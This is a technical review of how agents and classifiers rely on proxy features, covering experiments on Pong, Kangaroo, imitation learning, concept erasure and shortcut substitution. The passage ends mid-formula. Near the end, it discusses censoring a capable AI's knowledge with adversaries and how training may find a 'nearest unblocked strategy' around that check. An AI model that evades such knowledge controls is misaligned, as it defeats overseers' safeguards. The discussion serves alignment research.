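On ordinary Pong, the pruned agent, whose inputs excluded the opponent, averaged 17.5 over three training runs. The same kind of agent with all its inputs averaged 17.2, and a standard network learning from pixels averaged 16.4. The published score for a human player is 14.6. The pruned agent could also play the version with the invisible opponent, where the others had failed.

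The agent's list of objects is the same whether or not the game draws the opponent, so its choices must be the same too. Its success with the invisible opponent therefore follows from how it is built. The experiment's main contribution is the score of 17.5 on the ordinary game. Deleting the opponent did not guarantee that training would settle on the ball, or that the ball would be enough to win, but both turned out to be true.

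The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Delfosse and colleagues also removed a few redundant actions and other inputs they considered unimportant, including colours and several relations. These changes do not cast doubt on whether the agent stopped following the opponent, since it could not follow a paddle it received no information about. But the shorter list of inputs may have made it easier for the agent to learn about the ball.

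Hiding the opponent also removed useful information, since a human player would look at where the opponent is and aim elsewhere. The pruned agent can't do this, but according to Delfosse and colleagues it can win just by returning steep, near-vertical shots, which the opponent finds hard to catch. The ball comes off at a sharp angle if it strikes the outer three pixels at either end of the paddle, whereas a ball that strikes the middle goes back flat and is easy to return. Against Pong's simple opponent, the agent loses no points by not seeing where the opponent is. The missing information would presumably matter more against a player who had learned to expect steep shots.

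In another experiment, the team left the opponent visible to the agent and added a reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. Agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. The extra reward also made learning faster, since an agent early in training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200. But a designer must work out that the ball matters before adding this reward, whereas deleting the opponent requires knowing only that the opponent is irrelevant.

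Giving an agent a list of objects does not solve the problem by itself, because the list leaves the correlation between paddle and ball intact, as Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) stress in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. The correlation misled one of their own tools, which searches a game's memory for the equations that govern how objects move. Pong's opponent moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it, but the tool reported that the opponent moves at the ball's speed, which is simpler and nearly always right. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the opponent's movement changes with it. Such experiments should become easier to run because *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games as code that researchers can edit, so they no longer need to overwrite memory.

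### Kangaroo without the monkeys

A less successful case is the game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Monkeys attack her, and punching them earns points. Trained agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns about 4.5 times as many points as the rescue. This is a badly chosen reward rather than goal misgeneralization, because the game does award points for punching. It still gives some idea of what an agent learns once the distracting object is removed.

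In the HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on a version of Kangaroo with no monkeys or falling coconuts, so nothing blocked the kangaroo's way to her joey. Human players averaged 12,200 points on this version, up from 2,344 on the original, but the agents scored 0, as did random play. Without monkeys, the agents apparently never found any reward to learn from. They did learn to reach the joey in another version without monkeys, where the kangaroo started on a random floor and was sometimes close to the joey.

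The experimenters removed the monkeys from the game itself, not just from the agent's view, which is a more drastic change than hiding them. If they had only made the monkeys invisible, the agents might have kept earning points by punching at random. Removing the monkeys did not make the intended goal any easier to find. In Pong, the agent needed no help finding the goal, because a player that returns enough balls will eventually win a point.

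### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) provides the other well-known evidence. It studies *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns from records of an expert at work to predict the expert's action from the observation. The network receives no reward and does not act during training.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" illustrates the problem with a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. Suppose the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so a lit brake light in one frame is an excellent sign that the driver will be braking in the next. A network can predict the driver's actions very well by braking only when the light is on. When the network drives the car, however, the light comes on only if the network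 has already braked, so nothing prompts it to start braking. If the designers mask the dashboard, the network has to use what it sees on the road instead, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

The confusion arises because the previous situation and action affect both what is visible now and what the expert does now, so the two are correlated. Behavioural cloning learns p(A | X), the probability that the expert takes action A when the observation is X. Safe driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when an intervention sets the observation to X, in the *do*-notation that Suau and colleagues also use. For example, the brake light is correlated with braking, but switching it on by hand would not make a human driver brake.

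To test this, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents already trained by reinforcement learning. One set of imitators received an extra input showing the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this was a small symbol drawn on the screen. The other imitators had the same network design and demonstrations, but not the extra input.

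Imitators trained with and without the previous action as an input both learned to predict the expert's actions almost perfectly, even on recordings held back from training. Those without it approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitators given the previous action predicted better but played worse, so a designer who checked only predictive accuracy would have chosen the worse players.

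The Atari experiments tested hiding directly, because the symbol was either on the screen or absent. In MountainCar and Hopper, the experimenters replaced the previous action with random noise instead of deleting it, which is closer to randomising the feature than to hiding it. Those imitators still had an extra number in their input, which they could learn to ignore during training.

For more realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues cite results that Dequan Wang and others obtained in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, one with a record of the car's recent positions and one without. The network with the record predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse in the game, scoring 145 for distance against 269 for the other network, with 2.9 interventions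 against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The number of collisions varied a great deal between runs.

De Haan and colleagues take Wang and colleagues' result as strong evidence of causal confusion, since recent positions show what the driver has just been doing. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because Wang and colleagues had not set out to test it. Ordinary overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, because the network with the history did better on held-out recordings. But that network might also have performed badly on its own trajectories because they differed from a human driver's, not because it copied past actions.

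Discarding history can also do harm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) covers experts who know things that the recordings leave out. An imitator may need the history to work out what the expert knew, so the history can contain both the proxy and information that the task requires.

### Searching for what to hide

In the brake light example, it is easy to see which input to mask. De Haan and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when nobody knows which input is misleading. They trained a single network that can act with any combination of inputs hidden, then searched for the combination that works best.

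Suppose the observation X consists of n separate numbers. A mask G is a list of n zeros and ones, where 0 hides the corresponding number. The policy for a given mask is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here f is the network, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so hidden numbers become 0. The network also receives the mask so that it can distinguish a hidden number from one that was already 0. Each training example comes with a random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the numbers that remain. The trained network therefore contains a policy for each of the 2^n possible masks.

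There are far too many masks to try them all. With the 30 numbers that the method used for Pong, there would be about a billion. De Haan and colleagues therefore assume that each input makes its own separate contribution to performance. One version of the method uses trial runs:

1. Draw a mask at random, with probability proportional to exp(w · G). The list w has one weight for each input and starts at zero, so at first all masks are equally likely.
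2. Let the policy with that mask play one full episode, and record the total reward.
3. Fit w by linear regression to all the masks and rewards so far. An input's weight is an estimate of how much better the policy does when that input is visible.
4. Repeat, and in the end keep the inputs whose weights are positive.

The other version collects situations in which policies with different masks disagree most, queries the expert on what to do in them, and favours the masks whose policies match the expert's answers.

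On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct mask and closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. A few expert queries also identified it. DAgger, an established method that keeps asking the expert about situations the imitator gets into, needed hundreds of queries to do similarly well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

The Atari games required an extra step, because hiding single pixels would not hide a symbol. De Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each frame into 30 or 50 numbers, each ideally describing a separate aspect of the picture. Trial runs then improved performance substantially in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, the imitators did as well as ones that used the same compression but had never seen the symbol. Querying the expert did not help, perhaps because agreement with the expert only roughly predicts the score.

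The method depends on inputs that can be hidden separately. To check this, the team mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each new input contained some of the useful information and some of the previous action. No mask could then remove the previous action without also removing something the policy needed. Rewards fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

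Statistics on the recordings could not have replaced the trial runs. In MountainCar, the previous action, which was the misleading input, shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action. The two inputs that influenced the expert shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so the previous action looked more useful than one of them. Controlling for the previous situation did not separate the three inputs either, because all three figures then fell almost to zero.

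To see what the mask chosen by the search had kept in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the numbers it hid with random values and redrew the frame. The symbol for the previous action changed or became unreadable, while the ball and both paddles stayed where they were. The mask had hidden the proxy that the experimenters planted, but kept the opponent's paddle, which Delfosse and colleagues later identified as a proxy.

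The trial runs couldn't show that the opponent's paddle should be dropped, because they all took place in ordinary Pong, where following the opponent works. The expert was also a PPO agent, so it may well have been following the opponent too, in which case the paddle was a cause of its actions. The same difficulty would arise in CoinRun. As long as the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent earns full reward whether the search hides the coin or the wall. Trial runs can expose a proxy only in situations where it fails, so they can't show which of the two to hide.

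An imitator trained by behavioural cloning meets situations where a proxy fails as soon as it begins to act, because its own mistakes change what it observes. A reinforcement-learning agent acts throughout training. If it braked only when the brake light was already on, it would crash and lose reward, so it would probably unlearn the habit even with the light visible. De Haan and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested GAIL, an imitation method in which the imitator practises in the environment until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On Hopper, including the previous action made no significant difference to GAIL, although the method needed about 1,500 episodes of practice. Hiding proxy features would therefore probably help an agent trained on reward less than it helps imitators. The proxies that cause problems for such an agent are those that keep working throughout training.

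### A changed goal or a changed cue

In the successful cases, the agent had few features to choose from, or a picture compressed to a few numbers. The experimenters knew what the proxy was, and in the control tasks they had planted it themselves. They could remove it without damaging anything else, by deleting one object from a list or leaving one symbol off the screen, and the remaining features were enough to do the task well. Kangaroo shows what can happen when an agent has no easy path to the intended goal. When the proxy is a habit, such as going right in CoinRun, there is no feature to delete.

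It is harder to say whether hiding features changed these agents' goals. One could describe the original Pong agent as trying to win points and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Removing the paddle would then have given the agent a better way to pursue the same goal. One could also describe the agent as trying to stay level with the opponent, which would be a proxy goal. Delfosse and colleagues favour the second interpretation and call the failure goal misalignment.

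The test with the invisible opponent is weak evidence that the Pong agent had a misgeneralized goal. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, an agent with such a goal still acts competently but pursues something else. The Pong agent played about as badly as a random one, which looks more like a loss of capability. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles on its way to the wrong place.

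LazyEnemy is a better test, because the opponent's paddle is still there to follow. If the agent reliably moved level with the frozen paddle while a visible ball flew past, its behaviour would be better described as staying level with the opponent than as trying to return the ball. The low scores are consistent with this, but a confused agent would score badly too. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how closely the agent's paddle tracks the frozen one.

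The imitators are even further from having a proxy goal. A network that brakes when the light is on has learned a wrong rule about when to brake, but it doesn't competently bring about some other outcome instead of safe driving. These experiments are good evidence that hiding a feature can stop a learner from relying on it as a cue. Evidence about goals would require an agent that could pursue a different goal, such as one trained in a maze with two markers that always appear together. The experimenter would hide one marker during training, then show both in different places and see which one the agent heads for.

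## Methods of hiding a feature and how networks recover it

Deleting one entry from a list removed the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent's input. Most features are harder to remove because they leave traces elsewhere. An object may cast a shadow, push other objects around, or appear only in certain places. A network can learn to infer the hidden feature from these traces and use it much as if it had been visible. How well a feature stays hidden depends on the method and on the kind of reader it is hidden from.

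### What complete hiding requires

Let Z be the hidden feature and O′ everything the agent still receives. Complete hiding requires

I(Z; O′) = 0

Here I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which O′ reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; O′) = H(Z) − H(Z | O′)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before O′ is known, and H(Z | O′) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is zero exactly when Z and O′ are statistically independent. No network of any size can then guess Z from O′ better than chance, because no computation on O′ can add information about Z.

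Blanking pixels rarely meets this condition, because weak traces elsewhere in the picture add up. Suppose Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the remaining input contains five traces. Each matches Z 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A network that goes with the majority is right whenever at least three traces match:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With fifteen traces, the majority is right 95% of the time. A designer who finds and removes two of the five traces only brings the accuracy down from 84% to 78%. (Real traces often share a cause, so each new one usually adds less than this.)

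Removing all information about a proxy feature would also mean removing the intended feature, because the two occur together in training and one reveals the other. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always next to the end wall, so a designer who wanted to remove all information about whether the wall is on the screen would have to remove the coin too.

A weaker condition allows for this. If W is the intended feature, it requires

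I(Z; O′ | W) = 0

The agent's input may then reveal as much about the proxy (Z) as the intended feature (W) does, but no more. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for medical images. It uses *imputation* for guessing Z from W alone, and *conditional leakage* for whatever else the data reveals about Z. It also proves that if W and Z are associated, a representation that is independent of Z but still informative about W must have conditional leakage.

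In CoinRun, however, the weaker condition does not ensure that the wall is hidden. Seeing the coin is enough to tell whether the wall is there, so I(Z; O′ | W) is zero even when the wall is fully visible. An automatic method with only the training levels would therefore erase both the coin and the wall, or neither. He et al. avoid this by assuming that every combination of W and Z occurs in the data. A CoinRun designer would need either some levels where the coin and the wall appear separately, or to know what the wall looks like and paint over it by hand.

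### Deleting or blanking part of the input

Deleting an input guarantees that the agent can't use that input directly. It guarantees nothing about what the agent can compute from the others.

Delfosse and colleagues tested a very simple case of this with their Atari agents. They deleted all the computed relations between objects, such as distances, but left the objects' positions and other properties. This removed no information, because each relation can be calculated from those properties. Neural-network agents did noticeably worse on only one of nine games, *Seaquest*, while decision-tree agents did worse on six. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a neural network can recompute the relations internally and a decision tree can't. Each branch of a tree typically compares one number with a fixed threshold, so even subtracting one position from another takes a long series of branches. Deleting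 the relations therefore hid them at least partly from the decision-tree agents, but hardly at all from the neural-network agents.

In medical images, the traces are harder to identify. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, describes many attempts to remove whatever the networks were using. The table gives AUROC scores for one collection of chest X-rays. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random patient from a racial group above a random patient from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

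| Change to the X-ray | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97–0.98 |
| Brightest pixels dimmed, to remove bone density | 0.96 |
| Any one-ninth of the picture blanked | 0.90–0.91 |
| Noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64–0.72 |
| All but one-ninth of the picture removed | 0.60–0.88 |

The rows are not perfectly comparable because they cover different racial groups and, in some cases, different networks. The researchers also added noise and blur only to the test images, so networks trained on noisy or blurred images might have done better. Still, networks performed almost equally well whichever ninth of the picture was missing, and most ninths were informative by themselves. Networks could even predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

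The obvious explanations accounted for little of this. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the list of diagnoses predicted it with an AUROC of at most 0.61. Banerjee and colleagues could substantially reduce the networks' performance only by degrading the images so much that they would probably be useless for diagnosis too.

Race may be harder to recover from other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. They were worse at predicting race, and the race predictions did not carry over well to other hospitals. The networks seemed to be detecting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data. A network can still recover a hidden feature this way, but only where the same differences hold.

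### Training against an adversary

If nobody can list the traces of the hidden feature, a second network can be trained to detect them. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, wanted to make decisions about people that did not depend on characteristics such as gender. They note that dropping gender from the data is not enough, because other variables can contain information about it.

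Their method trains four networks together. An *encoder* turns the input into an internal representation, and an *adversary* tries to read the hidden feature from that representation. A *predictor* uses the representation for the actual task, and a *decoder* tries to reconstruct the original input from it. The combined loss is

L = α × reconstruction error + β × adversary's success + γ × prediction error

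where α, β and γ set the importance of each term. Training adjusts the adversary to increase L and the other networks to reduce it. Without the reconstruction and prediction terms, the encoder could fool the adversary by giving the same output for every input. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the policy would take the predictor's place.

If the adversary always predicted the feature as well as possible, reducing its accuracy to chance would remove all information about the feature. Edwards and Storkey do not guarantee this, because finding the best adversary at every step is unrealistic. They alternate between updating the adversary and updating the other networks, with no proof that the process converges. An adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak gradient, and a poor one gives it a misleading gradient. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*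 (2022) adds that censoring against a weak adversary may leave information that a stronger one could find.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that adversarial training can fail to hide a feature even from a network only as strong as the adversary. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative while hiding the author's race. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and dialect. The data contained equal numbers of every combination of sentiment and race, so guessing an author's race would be right 50% of the time.

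Without an adversary, a classifier could predict race from the network's representations with 64.5% accuracy. Adding an adversary appeared to work, as the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the network was trained to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new classifier predicted race with 63.1% accuracy.

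One likely reason is that the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing, whereas the new classifier trains on the output of a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the encoder had only memorised how to hide race in its training tweets, because a classifier could identify race from those too. They also found that the words in the most reliably identified tweets tended to be rare. Training may have updated the network's representations of those words too few times to remove the information about race.

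Making the adversary larger or giving it more weight helped in some tasks but not in others. Using five adversaries reduced the accuracy on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg also tested data that more closely resembled the proxy-feature case, in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group and 80% of the tweets with the other sentiment came from the other group. Race could be read with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary, 60.6% with one, and 58.6% with the best setting they found.

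### Linear erasure

Linear concept erasure offers a real guarantee, but against a limited class of readers. A *linear reader* multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change to a representation that defeats every such reader. In the simplest version, which requires knowing the hidden feature Z for every example, the edited representation is

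X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

X is the original representation, Σ_XZ is its covariance with the feature Z, Σ_ZZ is the variance of Z, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The subtracted term is what an ordinary linear regression would predict about X from Z. The result, X′, has zero covariance with Z, so if the feature is either present or absent, the average of X′ is the same in both cases.

A representation can still contain information about a feature when its average is the same with and without that feature. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 when the feature is absent, and −1 or +1 equally often when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so a linear probe learns nothing about the feature, but a neural network can recover it just by learning to ignore the sign.

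He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four large image models' representations of celebrity photographs. A linear classifier fitted to the same data then had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (chance), as LEACE guarantees, and on new photographs linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554. A small neural network still recovered the attributes with an AUROC between 0.863 and 0.903. If a designer applied linear erasure partway through an agent's network, the remaining layers could recover the feature in the same way.

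In their second experiment, He and colleagues studied a known shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so classifiers meant to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the tube instead. Of 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 1,423 showed a tube, and 1,253 of those also showed a collapsed lung. After the researchers erased the tube from the representations, linear readers' scores for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, because the erased direction also carried information about the lung. A small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. However, networks could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771 compared with 0.870 before.

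LEACE had therefore damaged the intended feature for linear readers without hiding the proxy from nonlinear ones. The variant proposed by He and colleagues removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis, following the weaker condition above. It left the tube about as detectable as LEACE had (0.767), but linear readers' score for detecting collapsed lungs rose back to 0.865. A method that other researchers had proposed for medical images made the tube easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis than it had been before any erasure.

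### Erasure against nonlinear readers

Two methods from 2026 are designed to stop nonlinear readers, as well as linear ones, from recovering the hidden feature. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces one of them, Obliviator, which repeatedly retrains an encoder to push the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion towards zero while preserving useful information. Roughly, this criterion measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation can correlate with smooth functions of the hidden feature. Under suitable mathematical conditions, it is zero only if the representation and the feature are independent.

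Obliviator was tested by training several kinds of nonlinear classifier to recover the feature it had erased. On three text datasets, the most successful classifier's accuracy was about chance. With the best earlier methods, it was still 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when a language model had been fine-tuned for the task.

This is much better than Elazar and Goldberg's results, but it does not prove that I(Z; O′) = 0. The method estimates dependence from a finite sample and assumes that any dependence has a smooth structure, and another classifier might still recover the feature. Erasure also reduced performance on the intended task more when the feature and the task label were more strongly associated in the data. The reduction was smaller with more capable language models. When the method used representations from a DeepSeek model and had access to the task labels, fully erasing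 gender only mildly reduced accuracy at predicting people's professions. Akbari and colleagues suggest that better models already keep the two kinds of information more separate.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove that, in an idealised case, no predictor can recover the erased feature from the representation. Their encoder produces the erased representation, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original from it. The decoder is also given the feature's value, because the erased representation is meant not to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the feature, the erasure has removed the feature and no other information.

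Simai and colleagues acknowledge that actual training is not guaranteed to reach this ideal. The proof also assumes that the hidden feature is independent of everything worth keeping. A proxy feature violates that assumption during training because it is, by definition, correlated with the intended feature. Slight violations did little damage in their simulations, but the correlation between the coin and the wall is much stronger.

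### Whether training pays for recovery

The experimenters trained the classifiers in these tests on examples labelled with the hidden feature, whereas an agent receives only reward. An agent might therefore have enough information to work out where a hidden wall is but never learn to do so. Most of the evidence above supports only the claim that a hidden feature can be recovered, not that training will make an agent recover it.

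Race was of no use for judging sentiment in Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data, yet the ordinary network's representations still revealed it. The words carried information about race, and nothing in training removed it. This does not show that the network used race to judge sentiment. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained a new final layer to predict race, which achieved AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.86. This doesn't prove that the disease detector relied on race, but it does suggest that recovering race would take little extra training, since one new layer was enough.

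*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that training encourages networks to recover a hidden feature. The imitators that de Haan and colleagues studied could read the expert's previous action directly from their input. Wen and colleagues instead gave imitators two successive observations of a simulated robot's joint positions, with no record of its actions. The difference between the two observations shows roughly what the robot has just done. As in the brake light example, predicting that the expert will repeat that action is usually accurate.

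The imitators learned to rely on previous actions. Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine, and in all six robot tasks the imitators were more predictable than the experts. In the one-legged hopping task, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. A walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating its last movement, and some running robots never started to move.

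Showing the imitator only the current observation would hide the previous action, but it would also hide how fast the robot was moving. In five of the six tasks, imitators given one observation did worse on average than those given two. Wen and colleagues therefore trained the imitator's encoder against an adversary that predicted the previous action from the encoder's output. They also gave the adversary the expert's next action, which the imitator was supposed to predict. Because the adversary already had the information that the two actions shared, the encoder could hinder it only by removing information about the previous action that was irrelevant to the next.

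Combined with a penalty on the total amount of information in the representation, the adversary raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296 in the walking task and from 293 to 1,086 in the hopping task. The experts scored 2,428 and 1,780 respectively. The improvement in reward was not significant when the imitators learned from images instead of joint positions. In the hopping task, a new network could recover the previous action from the representation and the next action together only about as well as from the next action alone, so the adversary passed the kind of test that Elazar and Goldberg's had failed.

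In the robot tasks, the hidden action was useful enough for training to pay for its recovery. When an agent could use the intended feature instead, the outcome should depend on which is cheaper. Marty and colleagues' comparison of rule lengths for classifiers gives a rough way to think about this. Hiding a proxy adds the length of the recovery procedure, K_recovery, to the proxy's rule. The intended rule then wins with n training examples if

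n × (e_proxy − e_intended) > K_intended − (K_proxy + K_recovery)

where e is the cost of a rule's errors per example, in bits. If recovery is exact, as with the Atari relations, hiding makes the proxy more expensive but no less reliable. If recovery is imperfect, the proxy also starts to fail during training.

In the example with five traces, an average of 0.55 bits of uncertainty about the proxy remains. Suppose the proxy predicted the label perfectly before masking, the intended feature still does, and the intended rule is 1,000 bits longer than the proxy rule, even after the proxy rule is lengthened to include recovering the proxy. About 1,800 examples would then be enough to favour the intended rule, whereas no number would have been enough without the mask. So a leaky mask may still help, by making the proxy unreliable while training can still correct the agent. This calculation assumes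 an ideal learner choosing between two rules, and a real agent may behave differently.

Hiding a feature also assumes that the designers have chosen the right thing to hide. AI alignment researchers have considered hiding whole subjects from a capable system, such as human psychology from a system that plays text-based adventure games. Adversarial networks would be trained to extract knowledge of the subject from the system's internal representations, and the system would be trained to remove that knowledge. To avoid ruining performance on the task, training would remove only knowledge that a simpler model, already known to be safe, lacks.

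The main objection is that the adversary needs a specific definition of what to look for. Training will then favour whatever works best without triggering that particular adversary, known as the *nearest unblocked strategy*. In CoinRun, an adversary that looked for the end wall would not detect an agent that counted its steps or watched the background. Designers could instead specify what the system may know and censor everything else, but they would then have to decide exactly which knowledge is relevant to the task.

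Even a well-defined adversary only changes how much the system gains by learning about a subject. For example, a system might do engineering inside a sealed box and be meant to know little about the world outside. Censoring would reduce the benefit of learning about its surroundings, but a sufficiently capable system might still find the most obvious facts about them worth learning.

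## Which feature takes over when one proxy is removed

Even perfectly hiding a proxy does not determine what the agent will learn instead. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle from their Pong agent, it relied on the ball instead. Sometimes an agent adopts another proxy, which is called *substitution*. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones. Researchers can easily miss this if they test only whether the model still uses the removed shortcut.

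### The Whac-a-Mole effect

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) measured substitution in image classifiers. Each picture in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The classifier had to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, just as often. The two shortcuts were independent, so both were misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

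An ordinary classifier was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix as in training. Accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was, and by 69.2 points when both were.

Li and colleagues then tried four established methods that use labels for the shortcut in each picture. Such methods generally reweight or resample the training pictures so that the labelled shortcut stops predicting the answer, which is closer to randomising a feature than to hiding it. With labels for the background only, all four reduced the loss from a misleading background, but the loss from a misleading object grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. With labels for the object only, the loss from a misleading background grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2. This growth in the loss from the unlabelled shortcut is the *Whac-a-Mole*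 effect, named after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. With both sets of labels, both losses shrank.

Tackling one shortcut made the classifiers worse on some pictures, but every method with only one set of labels beat ordinary training on the hardest ones, where both the background and the object were misleading. With background labels, for example, the loss fell from 68.5 points to between 25.2 and 58.9.

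The effect also appears with shortcuts that nobody planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Pasting a similar watermark onto every test picture cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues also retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures. This made it rely less on texture but slightly more on the watermark, which now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. (With 50 test pictures of cartons, that is a difference of three pictures.)

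The shortcut a designer finds can depend on how long the classifier has been trained. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, the classifier's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Two methods that guess the shortcut from a partly trained classifier therefore reduced reliance on the background and increased reliance on the object when they guessed after one pass, and did the reverse when they guessed after two.

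Li and colleagues propose a remedy that tackles several known shortcuts at once. It alters the training pictures differently for each shortcut, trains a separate final layer on each kind of alteration, and uses another layer to set how much each one counts. On UrbanCars, the three losses fell to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. A designer still has to know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

### A cue from the camera lens

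Designers can miss a shortcut because people can't see it. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on unlabelled photographs. The network received two square patches from the same photograph and had to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They hoped it would learn to recognise objects, since knowing that a cat's ear goes above its face helps with the task.

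The network could work out the relative position of two patches more easily by matching lines and textures that continued from one into the other. Doersch and colleagues therefore left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. For some photographs, the network still avoided the intended task by using *chromatic aberration*. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the picture. The separation between green and magenta in a patch then indicates where the patch lay on the lens, and once both positions are known, the relative position is trivial to work out.

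Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when their network treated some patches as similar because they came from the same part of the picture, regardless of what they showed. To check, they trained another network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Shifting green and magenta towards grey raised the error only to 0.321, so the patches still contained some information about position.

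This is weaker evidence of substitution than the UrbanCars results, because the experiment did not measure reliance on aberration before and after the gaps were added. The network might have used both cues from the start. The experiment does show that blocking the obvious cues was not enough. A later paper, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), uses a gentler fix: it blurs only the colour information, which preserves brightness detail and some of the colour pattern.

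### A theory of what happens to the remaining features

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a theory that accounts for both the harm and the benefit in UrbanCars. Suppose an input contains one intended feature and several shortcuts, each pointing to one of two equally common labels. Each feature points to the right label with its own fixed probability p, and once the label is known, the features are independent. A feature that points to a label then multiplies the odds of that label by p/(1 − p). Odds from independent features multiply, so their logarithms add. Alavi calls this logarithm the feature's *salience*:

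s = log(p / (1 − p))

A feature that is right half the time has a salience of 0, and one that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, weighs the features in exactly this way if it has enough data.

A shortcut is *covered* if the training data randomise it, so that it points to the right label only half the time. Its salience is then 0 and it drops out of the sum. For an input whose intended feature points to the right label, the classifier's *margin* is

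margin = s_intended + Σ s(aligned) − Σ s(misaligned)

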